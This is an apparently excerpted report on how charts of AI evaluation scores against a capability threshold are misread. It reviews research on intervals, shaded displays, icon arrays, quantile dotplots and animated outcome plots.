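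Everyone saw results from 1,000 slides of each boulder. Half saw 95% confidence intervals, which extended less than one metre either side of each average, and half saw 95% prediction intervals, which extended 30 metres either side. The prediction intervals were wider by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. The two boulders' results looked completely separate on the chart with confidence intervals and overlapped almost entirely on the chart with prediction intervals.

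The researchers recruited 2,400 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed 1,743 of them after excluding the rest, mostly for failing an attention check. When the caption described only what the chart showed, people who saw confidence intervals thought, on average, that the special boulder would win 86% of the time and offered 80 Ice Dollars for it. Those who saw prediction intervals thought it would win 67% of the time and offered 50 Ice Dollars. Both groups were too optimistic, but those who saw confidence intervals thought a boulder with a small advantage was close to certain to win.

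A second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, added a stronger boulder that would win 76% of the time. Readers shown prediction intervals estimated the chance of winning as 10 percentage points higher with the strong boulder than with the weak one. Those shown confidence intervals estimated it as only 3 points higher, partly because many had already answered close to 100% for the weak one. Participants also built the full distribution of slides they expected. All groups got the averages about right, but those who had seen confidence intervals imagined far too little variation, with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, compared with about 17.5 metres for those who had seen prediction intervals.

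Experts make this error too. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) ran three preregistered, randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings drawn with uncertainty about the average, with the spread of individual outcomes, or with both. Those who saw only uncertainty about the average significantly overestimated treatment effects. Showing both made readings more accurate without changing participants' other impressions of the research on average.

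The confidence interval is still the relevant range for comparing a score with a capability threshold. The 60% threshold applies to the share of the whole task pool that the model would solve, which is an average. A prediction interval of 40% to 68% would make the developer's estimate of that average look less precise than it is. Hofman and colleagues similarly allow that policymakers may care more about the average over a large group than about one person's result.

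In uplift studies, however, a small average gain can nearly double the number of novices able to cause real harm. Suppose evaluators score 1,000 novices on a dangerous task with a model's help and 1,000 without, and the results match those for the boulders, with averages of 104 and 100 and a standard deviation of 15.3. Suppose also that a novice who scores 130 could cause real harm. If scores follow a bell curve, 2.5% of the unaided novices would reach 130, compared with 4.5% of those with the model.

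An official who saw only confidence intervals and, like the participants, imagined a standard deviation of 11 would put the share with the model's help at 0.9%, a fifth of the true figure. The official would also overestimate how reliably the model helps a typical novice. The misreading therefore causes too much alarm if the danger comes from typical users and too little if it comes from a few exceptional ones.

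### When readers miss that a range shows uncertainty at all

Readers who make these mistakes at least know that the bar shows uncertainty. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, found that many people don't know this. They gave participants temperature forecasts with 80% prediction intervals, drawn as one bracket around the best forecast for the daytime high and another around the best forecast for the night-time low. A prominent key defined each number, but 36% of participants still mistook the bracket for a forecast of how the temperature would change over the day, with the top as the daytime high and the bottom as the night-time low.

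Joslyn and Savelli call this the deterministic construal error, mistaking a display of uncertainty for a display of a definite quantity. They found it by accident when they asked for the most likely temperature and some participants gave the value at the end of the bracket. They point out that most studies of uncertainty displays would miss the error because participants can tell from the questions that the picture is about uncertainty. People who open a chart on a web page don't get that hint.

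Savelli and Joslyn first blamed their own design and tried to improve it. They used broken lines and a bar with blurred ends, both of which visualisation experts recommend for suggesting uncertainty. They also turned the bracket around, moved the key inside the forecast, and added a separate line connecting the day's high to the night's low so that nobody would need to read the bracket as that range. People made the mistake about as often as before. Some made it even when the forecast gave a single temperature followed by a plus-or-minus figure, which meant they had to calculate the range themselves.

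When the same interval appeared as text instead of a picture, 94% of participants correctly identified the forecast high and low. The misreading affected some decisions about whether to issue a heat or frost warning, but overall people decided equally well with the bracket and with text.

Joslyn and Savelli attribute the error to a general tendency to replace a hard question with an easier one, since one outcome takes less effort to think about than many. They argue that it is more likely where people are used to seeing definite quantities drawn the same way, as on weather sites that show daily highs and lows. In one study they cite, a third of professional weather forecasters made the error, reading stronger colour on a map of the probability of rain as more rain.

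Nobody appears to have tested whether readers make this error with AI results, but they could. A reader could take a bar from 44% to 64% as the model's worst and best runs, or as its scores at the lowest and highest settings, since a developer might plausibly chart either of these definite quantities. An official who thought 64% was the best run would conclude that the model had already passed the threshold at least once. Readers of METR's chart already mistake its hours for a familiar quantity, although that mistake concerns the axis and not the error bar.

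### What intervals are good for, and what labels repair

These misreadings don't make a bare score preferable. In Savelli and Joslyn's experiments, people who received intervals were better at spotting unreliable forecasts, more decisive, and expected a narrower range of outcomes than people who received a single temperature. Readers who see only a single number assume their own range of uncertainty around it, and in these experiments that range was too wide.

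Intervals are also compact enough for one chart to show dozens of models, and most scientists and many officials have seen intervals before. An analyst can write the two ends in a sentence, whereas a curve or an animation is harder to put into words. *Why Figures with Error Bars Should Replace p Values* argues more broadly for using error bars instead of significance tests. Other formats don't always do better. Joslyn and Savelli describe an experiment on shipping decisions in which box plots, two more elaborate displays of ice thickness and a plain numerical statement all led to similar choices. But dotplots have outperformed intervals on some other tasks.

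Captions help with some errors much more than with others. Hofman and colleagues gave some participants a caption that described both the confidence interval and the prediction interval, whichever one the chart showed. The caption shrank the gap between confidence-interval and prediction-interval readers' estimates of the chance of winning from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.40, but it had less effect on the gap in what they would pay, which fell from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. Stretching the vertical axis of the confidence-interval chart to cover the full spread of slides lowered the average offer from 88 to 70, about halfway to the 52 that people offered with prediction intervals. Readers of the stretched chart still underestimated the variation between slides.

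Explanations did less to reduce the deterministic construal error. In a related experiment, a researcher read the key aloud to every participant before they began, but participants misread the bracket no less often. Padilla and colleagues describe studies in which people received extensive instructions and could explain afterward how to read the display correctly, yet the error had still influenced their judgments.

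Some of the more successful wordings ruled out a particular wrong answer instead of only defining the right one. Hurricane forecast maps often show a widening cone of possible paths, which many people read as a growing storm. Telling them that the width "tells you nothing about the size or intensity of the storm" weakened that impression. Fewer people misread "70% chance of rain" as a share of the area or of the day when the forecast added "30% chance of no rain".

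For the running example, a caption on the same principle might read: "The model solved 54 of 100 tasks. The line shows a 95% confidence interval, 44% to 64%, for the share of all similar tasks it would solve. The line does not show the model's best and worst runs." This wording is untested, and explicitly ruling out a misreading doesn't always prevent it, as the extra line on the temperature chart showed. If a memo concerns only one score, it may be safer to give the interval in a sentence and leave out the chart.

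Practice reduced misreading, although instruction had not. In the temperature experiments, participants were less likely to misread the bracket after the first trial, once they had used it to answer questions. Executives who receive the same format for every new model might also improve, but probably only if someone asks them to use it to answer questions.

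## Shaded and curved displays of the full range

Shaded and curved displays show how plausible each possible true value is, while an error bar shows two end points and leaves readers to guess how plausible the values between and beyond them are. These displays all start from a curve that gives the plausibility of each value, and they differ in how they display that curve.

If a model solves 54 of 100 tasks and the prior is flat, the distribution for its true success rate is Beta(55, 47). A density curve plots this distribution with the true success rate on the horizontal axis and plausibility as height. Readers can quickly see which values are most plausible and whether the curve leans to one side. Probabilities are harder to read because they correspond to areas. A reader has to judge by eye that the tail beyond 60% makes up 11% of the area under the curve. Bhatt and colleagues also note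 that people often mistake such plots for charts of measured values, so an executive might think the model's performance rises and then falls.

A violin plot turns the curve on its side and mirrors it, so that its width shows how plausible each value is. Several models can then share one vertical axis. Violin plots usually show the spread of the data, but when a model either solves or fails each task, that would produce two bulges, at 0 and 1. A violin plot for an evaluation score has to show uncertainty about the true rate instead, and its caption needs to explain this.

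A gradient plot is a strip of constant width in which colour fades as values become less plausible. The designer can make opacity proportional to probability density, or keep the colour solid across the 95% interval and fade it only outside.

Nested bands show the distribution more coarsely, with the middle 50%, 80% and 95% in progressively lighter shades. A fan chart repeats these bands at each date along a time axis, and they usually widen as the forecast extends further ahead.

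| Display | What shows plausibility | The running example at the 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Density curve | Height | Just under half the peak height |
| Violin plot | Width | Just under half the greatest width |
| Gradient plot, fading from the centre | Opacity | Just under half of full colour |
| Gradient plot, solid across the 95% interval | Opacity outside the interval | Full colour |
| Nested 50%, 80% and 95% bands | Which band a value falls in | Just inside the edge of the 80% band |

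The nested bands come closest to giving the exceedance probability without making the reader judge area or shade. The 80% band leaves 10% of the probability above it, and 60% is just inside its upper edge, so the chance of exceeding 60% is slightly over 10%. Readers can work this out only if they know that the bands leave equal probability on either side.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a chart of AI evaluation results that shows the full distribution and a 95% interval for each result.

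### Gradients and violins compared with columns

The main evidence for these displays comes from *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014), which reports three experiments with 240 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 36 graphs in a single format, presented as election polls, snowfall forecasts or fund payouts.

In the first experiment, 96 people saw an average with its margin of error, plus a red dot marking a possible outcome. They predicted whether the real result would be higher or lower than the dot, then rated their confidence and how likely the dot's outcome was. One group saw bar charts with 95% error bars. The others saw violin plots, gradient plots that were solid across the 95% interval, or modified box plots with boxes showing the 50% interval and whiskers showing the 95% interval.

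People made the sensible prediction, that the result would be on the same side of the dot as the average, in 83% of trials with columns, 87% with box plots and about 89% with gradient and violin plots. Only the column readers showed the within-the-bar bias, favouring dots below the average. Average confidence was about 5.1 out of 7 with gradient and violin plots and 4.9 with columns and box plots.

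Another 96 people compared two averages, such as two candidates' poll results. Nearly everyone picked the leader regardless of format, but those who saw columns predicted more lopsided results and were more confident, even when the difference was not statistically significant (4.4 out of 7, compared with 4.15 for the other formats).

The remaining 48 people saw columns with the possible outcome written underneath. For half of them, the margin of error also appeared only as text. That removed the within-the-bar bias, but the share of trials with sensible predictions fell from 92% to 62% while confidence rose. A developer who publishes plain columns with the margin of error in a caption is using roughly this format.

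These results are stronger evidence against columns than for fading edges. The box plot also has sharp edges, but it did not produce the within-the-bar bias, and people compared two averages about as well with it as with the gradient. The clearest advantage of gradients and violins over the box plot was about a quarter of a point of confidence on a seven-point scale. Correll and Gleicher did not test a dot with an error bar, the form METR uses. They found no reason to prefer gradients to violins, and they measured predictions rather than decisions with something at stake.

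Shaded and curved displays may be only slightly better than ordinary error bars for showing a single score. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) found that people were about equally accurate with violin plots and error bars on most questions about one quantity.

### The cliff effect

Fading edges might do more to reduce the cliff effect, the sharp drop in confidence at a conventional boundary. A model that solves 50 of 100 tasks has a 95% interval that ends at 59.8%, just below the threshold. If it solves one more, the interval ends at 60.8%, just above it. The exceedance probability rises only from about 2% to about 3%, but a reader who checks whether the bar crosses the line would find the first chart reassuring and the second alarming.

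In *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020), Helske, Helske and colleagues measured this cliff effect in researchers who use statistics in their work. In the first experiment, 113 of them saw results from invented drug trials and moved a slider to show how confident they were that the drug increased body weight. The size of the cliff was the fall in confidence between a p-value of 0.04 and one of 0.06. Those results are 2.05 and 1.88 standard errors from zero, a difference of less than one task in 100 on a test with a standard error of 5 points.

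In a second experiment, 37 researchers compared a treatment group with a control group. The experiment dropped the text format and added a violin plot with visible steps at the 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 99.9% intervals.

| Display | Average drop, one result against zero | Average drop, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Text with p-value and interval | 19 points | Not tested |
| 95% confidence interval | 23 points | 7 points |
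| Gradient plot | 10 points | 1 point |
| Smooth violin plot | 13 points | 1 point |
| Stepped violin plot | Not tested | 6 points |

In the first experiment, the drop was 29 points on a scale of 0 to 100 for the ordinary interval and 15 for both the gradient and the violin, according to a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants. The gradient and violin about halved the drop but didn't remove it. Some of it may have remained because every display still had a visible boundary at 95%, where the p-value crosses 0.05. Helske and colleagues suggest testing displays without one.

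With every display, the cliff effect was largest among the 21 participants from statistics and machine learning. Among the 26 from the physical and life sciences, the choice of display made little difference. These groups are small, but the first most closely resembles the people who analyse AI evaluations, and its result gives no reason to think that statistical training protects against the effect. The full sample probably understates the problem, because some participants were recruited through a forum whose members campaign against all-or-nothing readings of statistics.

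Some participants grew more confident as the evidence got weaker, most noticeably visualisation and human-computer interaction researchers looking at gradient and violin plots. Such answers could make the cliff in confidence look smaller than it is. When Helske and colleagues removed most of these answers, the estimated drops grew slightly and the conclusions stayed the same.

The cliff effect almost disappeared in the second experiment. The sample was small, but Helske and colleagues think the effect may be stronger when people compare an estimate with a fixed value than when they compare two estimates. A capability threshold is a fixed value, so the larger drops in confidence in the first experiment are probably the better guide for AI results.

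### A smudge plot for AI evaluations

Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* also proposes replacing error bars with a "smudge plot". The plot is solid across the 95% interval, then fades to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval. For a result of 54 out of 100, the colour would be solid from 44% to 64%, faint by 41% and 67%, and almost gone by 38% and 70%.

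These opacities match the rule Correll and Gleicher used, in which opacity is proportional to the share left outside the interval. A 95% interval leaves out 5% and gets full colour. A 99% interval leaves out 1%, so it gets a fifth of that opacity, and a 99.9% interval gets a fiftieth. But their fade came from a bell-shaped distribution, which Arawjo considers a poor fit for typical AI evaluations. His version doesn't require a particular shape, and the analyst can use any suitable method to calculate intervals at the three levels. Arawjo prefers this display to a violin plot because it is narrower and easier to draw in a text-only terminal.

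Arawjo bases the proposal on studies of similar charts and reports no test of the smudge plot itself. He was considering making it the default in his software, *evalstats*, but the documentation for version 0.2.0 describes ordinary interval plots and doesn't mention the smudge plot.

The fade would make the charts for the models that solved 50 and 51 tasks look nearly the same, as they should. At the 60% line, the colour would be over nine tenths of full strength for the first model and at full strength for the second.

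The fade helps much less with a score of 54%. The 60% threshold falls inside the solid part, where the colour is the same as at 54%. An official could see that 60% is plausible but not that the chance of reaching it is about 11%. Fading begins at 64%, and the chance that the true rate is that high is only about 2%. The fade therefore distinguishes only among small probabilities, and an official who would act on a 5% or 10% chance needs those distinctions closer to the centre.

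Arawjo suggests in a note that fading from a 90% interval might work better for comparing models. In the running example, the solid part would then end at 62%, still past the 60% threshold. For the threshold to fall in the fade, the solid part could cover at most a 77% interval. Nested bands or a printed "11%" would be more useful for this decision.

### Objections to shading and smooth curves

People are poor at judging opacity. Correll and Gleicher accept that viewers may distinguish only a few levels and that screens reproduce them differently. Several of Helske's participants found the gradient hard to see, and 13 complained that the strip's width had no meaning. Petek, Nabergoj and Štrumbelj (2025), in *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics*, create shading by redrawing a chart for many resampled datasets and averaging the images. A small mark that moves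 a lot between redrawings ends up almost invisible, so a more uncertain result can look less uncertain. They rescale the shades to make faint ones darker while keeping their order, but a patch twice as dark is then no longer twice as probable.

Correll and Gleicher reply that imprecision is a "beneficial difficulty" because it discourages exact comparisons that the data can't support. Readers do seem to get the general message. In pilot tests for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), a gradient fill made a density plot seem fuzzier. The reply is convincing for a reader tempted to rank a score of 54 above one of 53, but weaker for a regulator who needs to tell a 2% chance from a 10% one. Blurred ends also did not reduce misreading in the temperature experiments.

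Fading also makes it hard to see where an interval ends. Designers can restore the edges by marking steps. The stepped violin was the most popular format in Helske's second experiment, and seven participants specifically praised the steps. But it produced almost as large a cliff as the ordinary interval. This result is tentative because a few people with very large drops account for much of the average, though it makes sense that clear edges would bring back some of the all-or-nothing reading. The capability threshold should be a sharp line on any of these charts, because the developer set it exactly.

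The most important objection for small AI tests is that a smooth shape can suggest more knowledge of the distribution than anyone has. Suppose a model solves 19 of 20 tasks. A gradient based on the usual bell-curve formula would be solid from 85% to 105%, even though a score cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%. A fade also shows the far tails, which depend most on the formula's assumptions. Even away from the extremes, the shape is accurate only if the analysis behind it is. If the 100 tasks in the running example came in 20 families of related tasks, the solid part would extend to about 68%, a value that the original smudge plot shows at less than a fifth of full strength.

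Error bars depend on the same assumptions, so going back to them would not solve the problem. One alternative is to show that the curve itself is uncertain. Piccolotto, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization With jk-Plots*, plot the raw data beneath many curves that could plausibly have produced them. The curves differ visibly when there are few observations and converge as more data are added. This doesn't protect against choosing the wrong family of curves. When the researchers applied their default bell-shaped model to lopsided data, an ordinary box plot showed the lopsidedness more accurately. The experts they interviewed also doubted that people with little statistical training would understand the plots, although one, a data scientist, thought such readers would still see that the result was uncertain.

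### Fan charts at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's quarterly reports long used fan charts, which showed the most likely path for growth and inflation inside a fan of probabilities. In a 2024 review, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke told the Bank to drop them, arguing that they had "weak conceptual foundations" and received "little attention from the public", according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. The Bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations.

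In April 2026 the Bank of England replaced its single central projection with three scenarios. Two months later its chief economist, Huw Pill, complained that scenarios encourage members of the rate-setting committee to focus more on their own views and less on the collective one (Cyprus Mail, *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy*, 2026). An AI developer's safety advisory group, which also has to agree on one recommendation, could have the same problem if analysts gave it several scenarios instead of one distribution.

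## Displays that count possible outcomes

Icon arrays, quantile dotplots and hypothetical outcome plots let a reader count outcomes to find the 11% chance that the true rate is at least 60%. On a density curve or a shaded strip, the reader has to judge an area or a depth of colour by eye. An icon array is a grid of figures, here 100 of them with 11 coloured. A quantile dotplot stacks a small number of dots along an axis, each representing an equally likely value, and in the running example 2 of 20 dots lie at or above the 60% threshold. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible true rate, and about one frame in nine reaches 60%.

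### Why a count may be easier to grasp

The argument for showing counts began with research on word problems. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the quantile dotplot, cites the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage's finding that untrained people reasoned better about probability when a problem was worded as 10 out of 100 instead of 10%. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones to patients, gives the usual reasons. A count specifies the group it refers to, such as 100 people like the patient, avoids the abstract idea of a probability, and suits the way people naturally think about proportions.

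Describing the group that a count refers to takes more care with an AI result, because the model has only one true success rate. The "11 in 100" refers to imaginary models. If models' true rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, then of every 100 models that solved exactly 54 of 100 tasks, about 11 would have a true rate of 60% or more.

Experiments have produced mixed results on how much it helps to use counts. In one study in *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis*, 39% of participants solved a problem worded in counts, compared with 14% for the same problem in probabilities. In a harder version, the figures were 9% and 2%. But *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?* found almost no difference. On its easier question, 26% of participants were right with counts and 23% with percentages, a gap that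 could be due to chance. On the harder one, about 15% were right with either format.

Officials reading a safety chart usually only need to take in a probability that an analyst has already calculated, not solve a problem like this. The evidence on whether counts help with this simpler task is mixed. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 articles on how the public reads single probabilities about health. One study found slightly better recall with counts, another found the reverse, and a third found that people could pick out percentages more easily in a table of facts about a drug.

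Counts have a clearer advantage when readers must work out the difference between two risks. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that readers do this more easily with rates such as "12 in 100" than with percentages or rates such as "1 in 8". The "1 in 8" form also affects how large a risk seems, according to *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues). A developer reporting on several models should therefore write "11 in 100" and "22 in 100" rather than "1 in 9" and "1 in 5", where the larger number goes with the smaller risk.

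### Icon arrays

An icon array shows the whole group as well as the part affected. This is meant to prevent denominator neglect, which is comparing the number of people affected in each group while ignoring the groups' sizes. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment in which participants were told that 5 of 100 patients who took a drug died, compared with 80 of 800 who did not take it. The drug halved the risk, from 10% to 5%, but the effect looks much larger to someone who compares 5 with 80. When the information was given only as numbers, 71% of participants with low numeracy (skill with numbers) overestimated the benefit, as did 25% of those with high numeracy. Executives who are comfortable with figures can therefore make the same mistake.

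Readers of AI test results can make the same mistake. If one model succeeds in 6 of 50 attempted attacks and another in 15 of 300, the second has more successes but less than half the success rate. Two icon arrays of 100 figures each, with 12 coloured in one and 5 in the other, would make the difference clear. *Beyond Fracture Probability* concludes that icon arrays reduce denominator neglect and improve understanding even among people with very low numeracy.

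Most of this advantage is over numbers alone. *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* cites a systematic review which found that icon arrays and bar graphs both improve comprehension, "with neither being clearly superior". *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* notes that there is little evidence that icon arrays work better than other graphics for people with low numeracy. It cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for those on low incomes, understood risks better from bar graphs and preferred them.

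Icons did better in other trials. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised online survey, an array of 100 human figures was the most popular format and the one most often read correctly. Participants in *Too Worried to Judge* found icons easier to understand than written counts, and with icons their judgements of risk changed more when the probabilities changed. Using a graphic probably matters more than whether it is an icon array or a bar, and the graphic should also show the number. Ancker and colleagues' review found that people calculated better from bar charts with printed values than from bars or numbers alone. It also found that people remembered probabilities better from arrays of human figures than from arrays of blocks.

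An icon array has two weaknesses for AI results. It has no axis, so a reader can see the 11% chance but not how far the score is from the threshold. The running example could also produce two different arrays of 100 icons, one with 54 coloured for the tasks solved and one with 11 coloured for the chance that the model has reached the threshold. An official could easily mistake the second for the first and conclude that the model fails almost every task. Human-shaped icons would look less like tasks, but the caption needs to explain what the icons count.

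Every counting display has trouble with very small probabilities. An array of 100 figures can't show a chance below 1% without colouring part of a figure. A chance of 1 in 1,000 needs 1,000 figures, and at 1 in 100,000 the figures would be too small to see. Showing only the affected figures saves space but removes the comparison with the unaffected figures, which makes the format useful, and *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites evidence that this omission makes risks seem larger. If only the rarer risk gets a bigger grid, one coloured figure in 1,000 looks much like one in 100. For a very unlikely but catastrophic outcome, a printed number with the same denominator for every risk is probably safer than a picture.

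### Quantile dotplots

A quantile dotplot keeps the axis and shows the whole distribution. To draw one with 20 dots, the analyst divides the distribution into 20 slices of equal probability and puts a dot at the median of each. The dots therefore mark quantiles, the values with 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on up to 97.5% of the probability below them. The analyst then stacks nearby dots into columns, which are tallest where values are most plausible and roughly follow the shape of the density curve. Kay and colleagues use quantiles because randomly drawn dots would make a different picture each time.

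For 54 tasks out of 100, the lowest dot is at about 44% and the three highest are at about 59.6%, 61% and 63%. A reader can count two of the 20 dots, or 10%, past the threshold. If a column centred on 60% included the dots at 59.6% and 61%, readers couldn't tell which side of the threshold each dot was on, so the designer should start a new column at the threshold.

With 20 dots, the count rounds the chance to the nearest 5%. Two dots past the threshold could mean anything from 7.5% to 12.5%, and a chance below 2.5% puts no dots there. If the 100 tasks came in 20 families of related tasks, the chance would rise to about 21% and four dots would be past the threshold. If the model's predecessor had solved only 6 of 20 tasks, the chance would fall to about 1% and no dots would be past the threshold, so an official might wrongly conclude that the model could not have reached it. More dots show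 the chance more precisely, with 5 of 50 or 11 of 100 past the threshold in the running example, but they take longer to count.

Kay and colleagues tested this trade-off with 541 people, nearly all of them users of OneBusAway, an app that predicts when buses will arrive. Each person saw four displays of a bus's likely arrival time: a density curve, 20 dots, 100 dots, and 50 thin stripes that were closest together at the most likely times. Participants used a slider to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that the bus would come within ten minutes.

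People slightly overestimated the chances with all four displays, but their estimates varied least with 20 dots. When the true chance was 50%, estimates typically varied by 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with either 100 dots or the density curve, and 16 with stripes. Under the researchers' statistical model, the spread at a true chance of 11% would be about 7 points with 20 dots and 8 with the density curve. The improvement with 20 dots is too small to help an official tell a 5% chance from a 10% one.

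These results suggest that counting helps only when there are few objects to count. People can tell at a glance how many objects there are up to about five, and the columns of a 20-dot plot are rarely taller than that. Kay and colleagues think that with 100 dots or 50 stripes, people stop counting and judge the area or shade instead. Dot plots suit a capability threshold near the edge of the distribution, because the reader only has to count the few dots beyond it.

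People were also more confident in their answers with 20 dots, and the more confident ones tended to be slightly more accurate, which was not true of the other displays. But they rated the dots 43 out of 100 for visual appeal, compared with 66 for the density curve.

Better estimates don't guarantee better decisions, so Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, paid people according to how well they timed their arrival at a simulated bus stop. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins for each minute at home watching television and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. They chose when to arrive, found out when the bus came, and tried again with a new forecast, up to 40 times. The coins were converted to a bonus of a dollar or two.

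The 408 participants each used one of ten displays. The researchers scored each decision by its average payoff as a share of the best possible, so that luck didn't affect the score. By the last trial, people with 50-dot plots made decisions worth 97% of the best possible payoff, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Their decisions were also more consistent. People with 20-dot plots did nearly as well.

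A cumulative curve also led to better decisions, although it gives people nothing to count. Its height at each time showed the chance that the bus had not yet come. In the running example, such a curve would have a height of 11% at the 60% threshold. The curve's success suggests that counting is only one way to help. Both the dots and the curve let people find the chance of an outcome beyond a chosen point without estimating an area. Intervals and density curves don't, and they led to worse decisions.

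How well a sentence worked depended on the probability it gave. Some participants read only the most likely arrival time and the chance (60%, 85% or 99%) that the bus would come at or after a second time. The 60% and 99% versions worked about as well on average as 20 dots, but the 85% version was hardly better than no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues point out that a sentence with one probability can't be adapted to situations where mistakes have different consequences. A memo stating that the true rate is 95% likely to be below 62% has this weakness, because an official still wouldn't know the chance that the rate is 60% or more.

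Practice accounts for part of the result. Decisions with the best displays improved by about 5 percentage points over the 40 trials, so at the start they were only about as good as the decisions people made without uncertainty information at the end. Participants found out after every choice whether they had caught the bus. A regulator makes a few release decisions a year and may never learn a model's true rate, so is unlikely to improve this way on the job. Practice on past or invented results might produce the same improvement.

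### Hypothetical outcome plots

A hypothetical outcome plot shows possible values one at a time instead of as dots. It briefly displays a random value from the distribution as a line on the chart, then replaces it with another. More plausible values appear more often. A viewer can count how often the line reaches the threshold or get a rough sense of the frequency by watching.

Hullman and colleagues compared this animation with error bars and violin plots in an experiment with 288 people, 96 for each display. Participants saw measurements of chemicals in vials of seawater and estimated how often one chemical's measurement would exceed a marked value or another chemical's measurement. The error bars covered 95% of individual vials, so participants did not have to reason about uncertainty in an average. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the questions.

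| Question and correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chemical beyond a mark, 5% | 14 | 35 | 21 |
| One chemical beyond a mark, 12% | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| B higher than A, 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| B higher than A, measurements correlated, 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| B highest of three, 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

The second row is closest to the running example, and the animation had no advantage there. None of the displays did well. With an average error of 11 to 14 points, many people could not have told a true chance of 12% from 1% or 25%. The animation did better in the first row, where the distribution was narrow, but Hullman and colleagues could not explain why violin plots did so badly there and wanted more research before relying on that result.

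The animation was far better for comparing quantities. A viewer only has to notice which line is higher in each frame, whereas error bars and violin plots require a calculation that few people can do in their heads. Many participants who saw those displays put the chance that B was higher below 50%, even though B's average was visibly higher. Hullman and colleagues suspect that these participants either did not know how to answer or answered an easier question about the gap between the averages.

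An animation could help a developer show whether a new model is more capable than the last, because each frame shows values drawn jointly for both models and so reflects the correlation between their results. A chart of the difference with a single interval also reflects that correlation, and is simpler. Hullman and colleagues left that chart out of their experiment because it would have given participants the answer. Their result is therefore a good reason to avoid separate error bars, but not to choose an animation over a chart of the difference.

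A viewer's estimate from the animation depends partly on luck, because the frames are a random sample. The share of frames that reach the threshold therefore has a standard error, just as a test score does. In the experiment, each frame lasted 0.4 seconds and people typically watched about 89 of them, or 36 seconds. For the 11% chance, 89 frames give a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, so even a viewer who counted perfectly could get 5% or 17%. About one in ten people who watched for only 8 seconds, or 20 frames, would see no frame reach the threshold. If the chance were 1%, about two in five viewers would see none even after 89 frames.

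Designers can remove most of the luck by using the 20 values in a quantile dotplot as the frames, shuffling them and repeating the loop. Exactly two frames in each loop would then reach 60%. The viewer would still have to watch a whole loop, and an outcome with a 1% chance would not appear.

An animation also can't go into a printed briefing. The designer could print the frames side by side, but Hullman and colleagues think a page of 90 tiny charts would be daunting, and with fewer charts, luck again affects which outcomes the reader sees. The designer could instead draw many outcomes on one chart, as some weather forecasts do with possible storm paths.

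Viewers might also misunderstand what a frame shows. In the seawater experiment, each frame showed one vial, which is easy to picture. For an evaluation result, each frame shows a possible true success rate, and Hullman and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could explain that kind of frame to the public. An executive might reasonably think each frame is another run of the test. If the frames showed possible scores on a new 100-task test, about one in five would reach 60%, instead of one in nine, because a new score would add its own sampling error.

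Medical research gives little support for animating a single probability. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) found that only 24 of 181 studies of health graphics had tested animation or interactivity. Some showed a series of patients with and without a disease, much like a hypothetical outcome plot, and others moved the coloured figures around an icon array to convey randomness. There was no strong evidence that these worked better than still graphics. In one trial, people did worse with moving icon arrays and preferred the still ones. The paper suggests that movement may distract people from judging how large the probability is. Together with the 12% row in the table, this is a fairly strong argument against using an animation for one score and one threshold.

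### When the best display for estimating is not the best for deciding

Of these three formats, the quantile dotplot looks the most promising for a threshold, but the studies so far tested it with different tasks from the animation. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared the dotplot and the animation directly with 95% intervals and density curves. It analysed answers from 622 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, each of whom used one format, half the time with a line marking the average.

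Participants played a fantasy sports game in which each chart showed the points a team might score with and without a new player. They first estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player than without, then decided whether to pay for the player. The player cost $1 million in game money, and winning an award brought $3.17 million. Participants also earned real bonuses for good results.

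Without the player, the team had a 50% chance of winning the award. Paying for the player was worthwhile on average only if that chance rose by more than 1/3.17, or about 32 percentage points, to 82%. A team with a player that good would outscore the team without the player 74 times out of 100. This is lower than 82% because it depends on two uncertain scores, while the chance of winning depends on one uncertain score and a fixed target.

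The researchers also varied the spread of the scores but kept the axis the same. For each format, they compared the point at which people were as likely to pay as not with the point at which paying became worthwhile. The table shows the results for decisions made when the spread was small.

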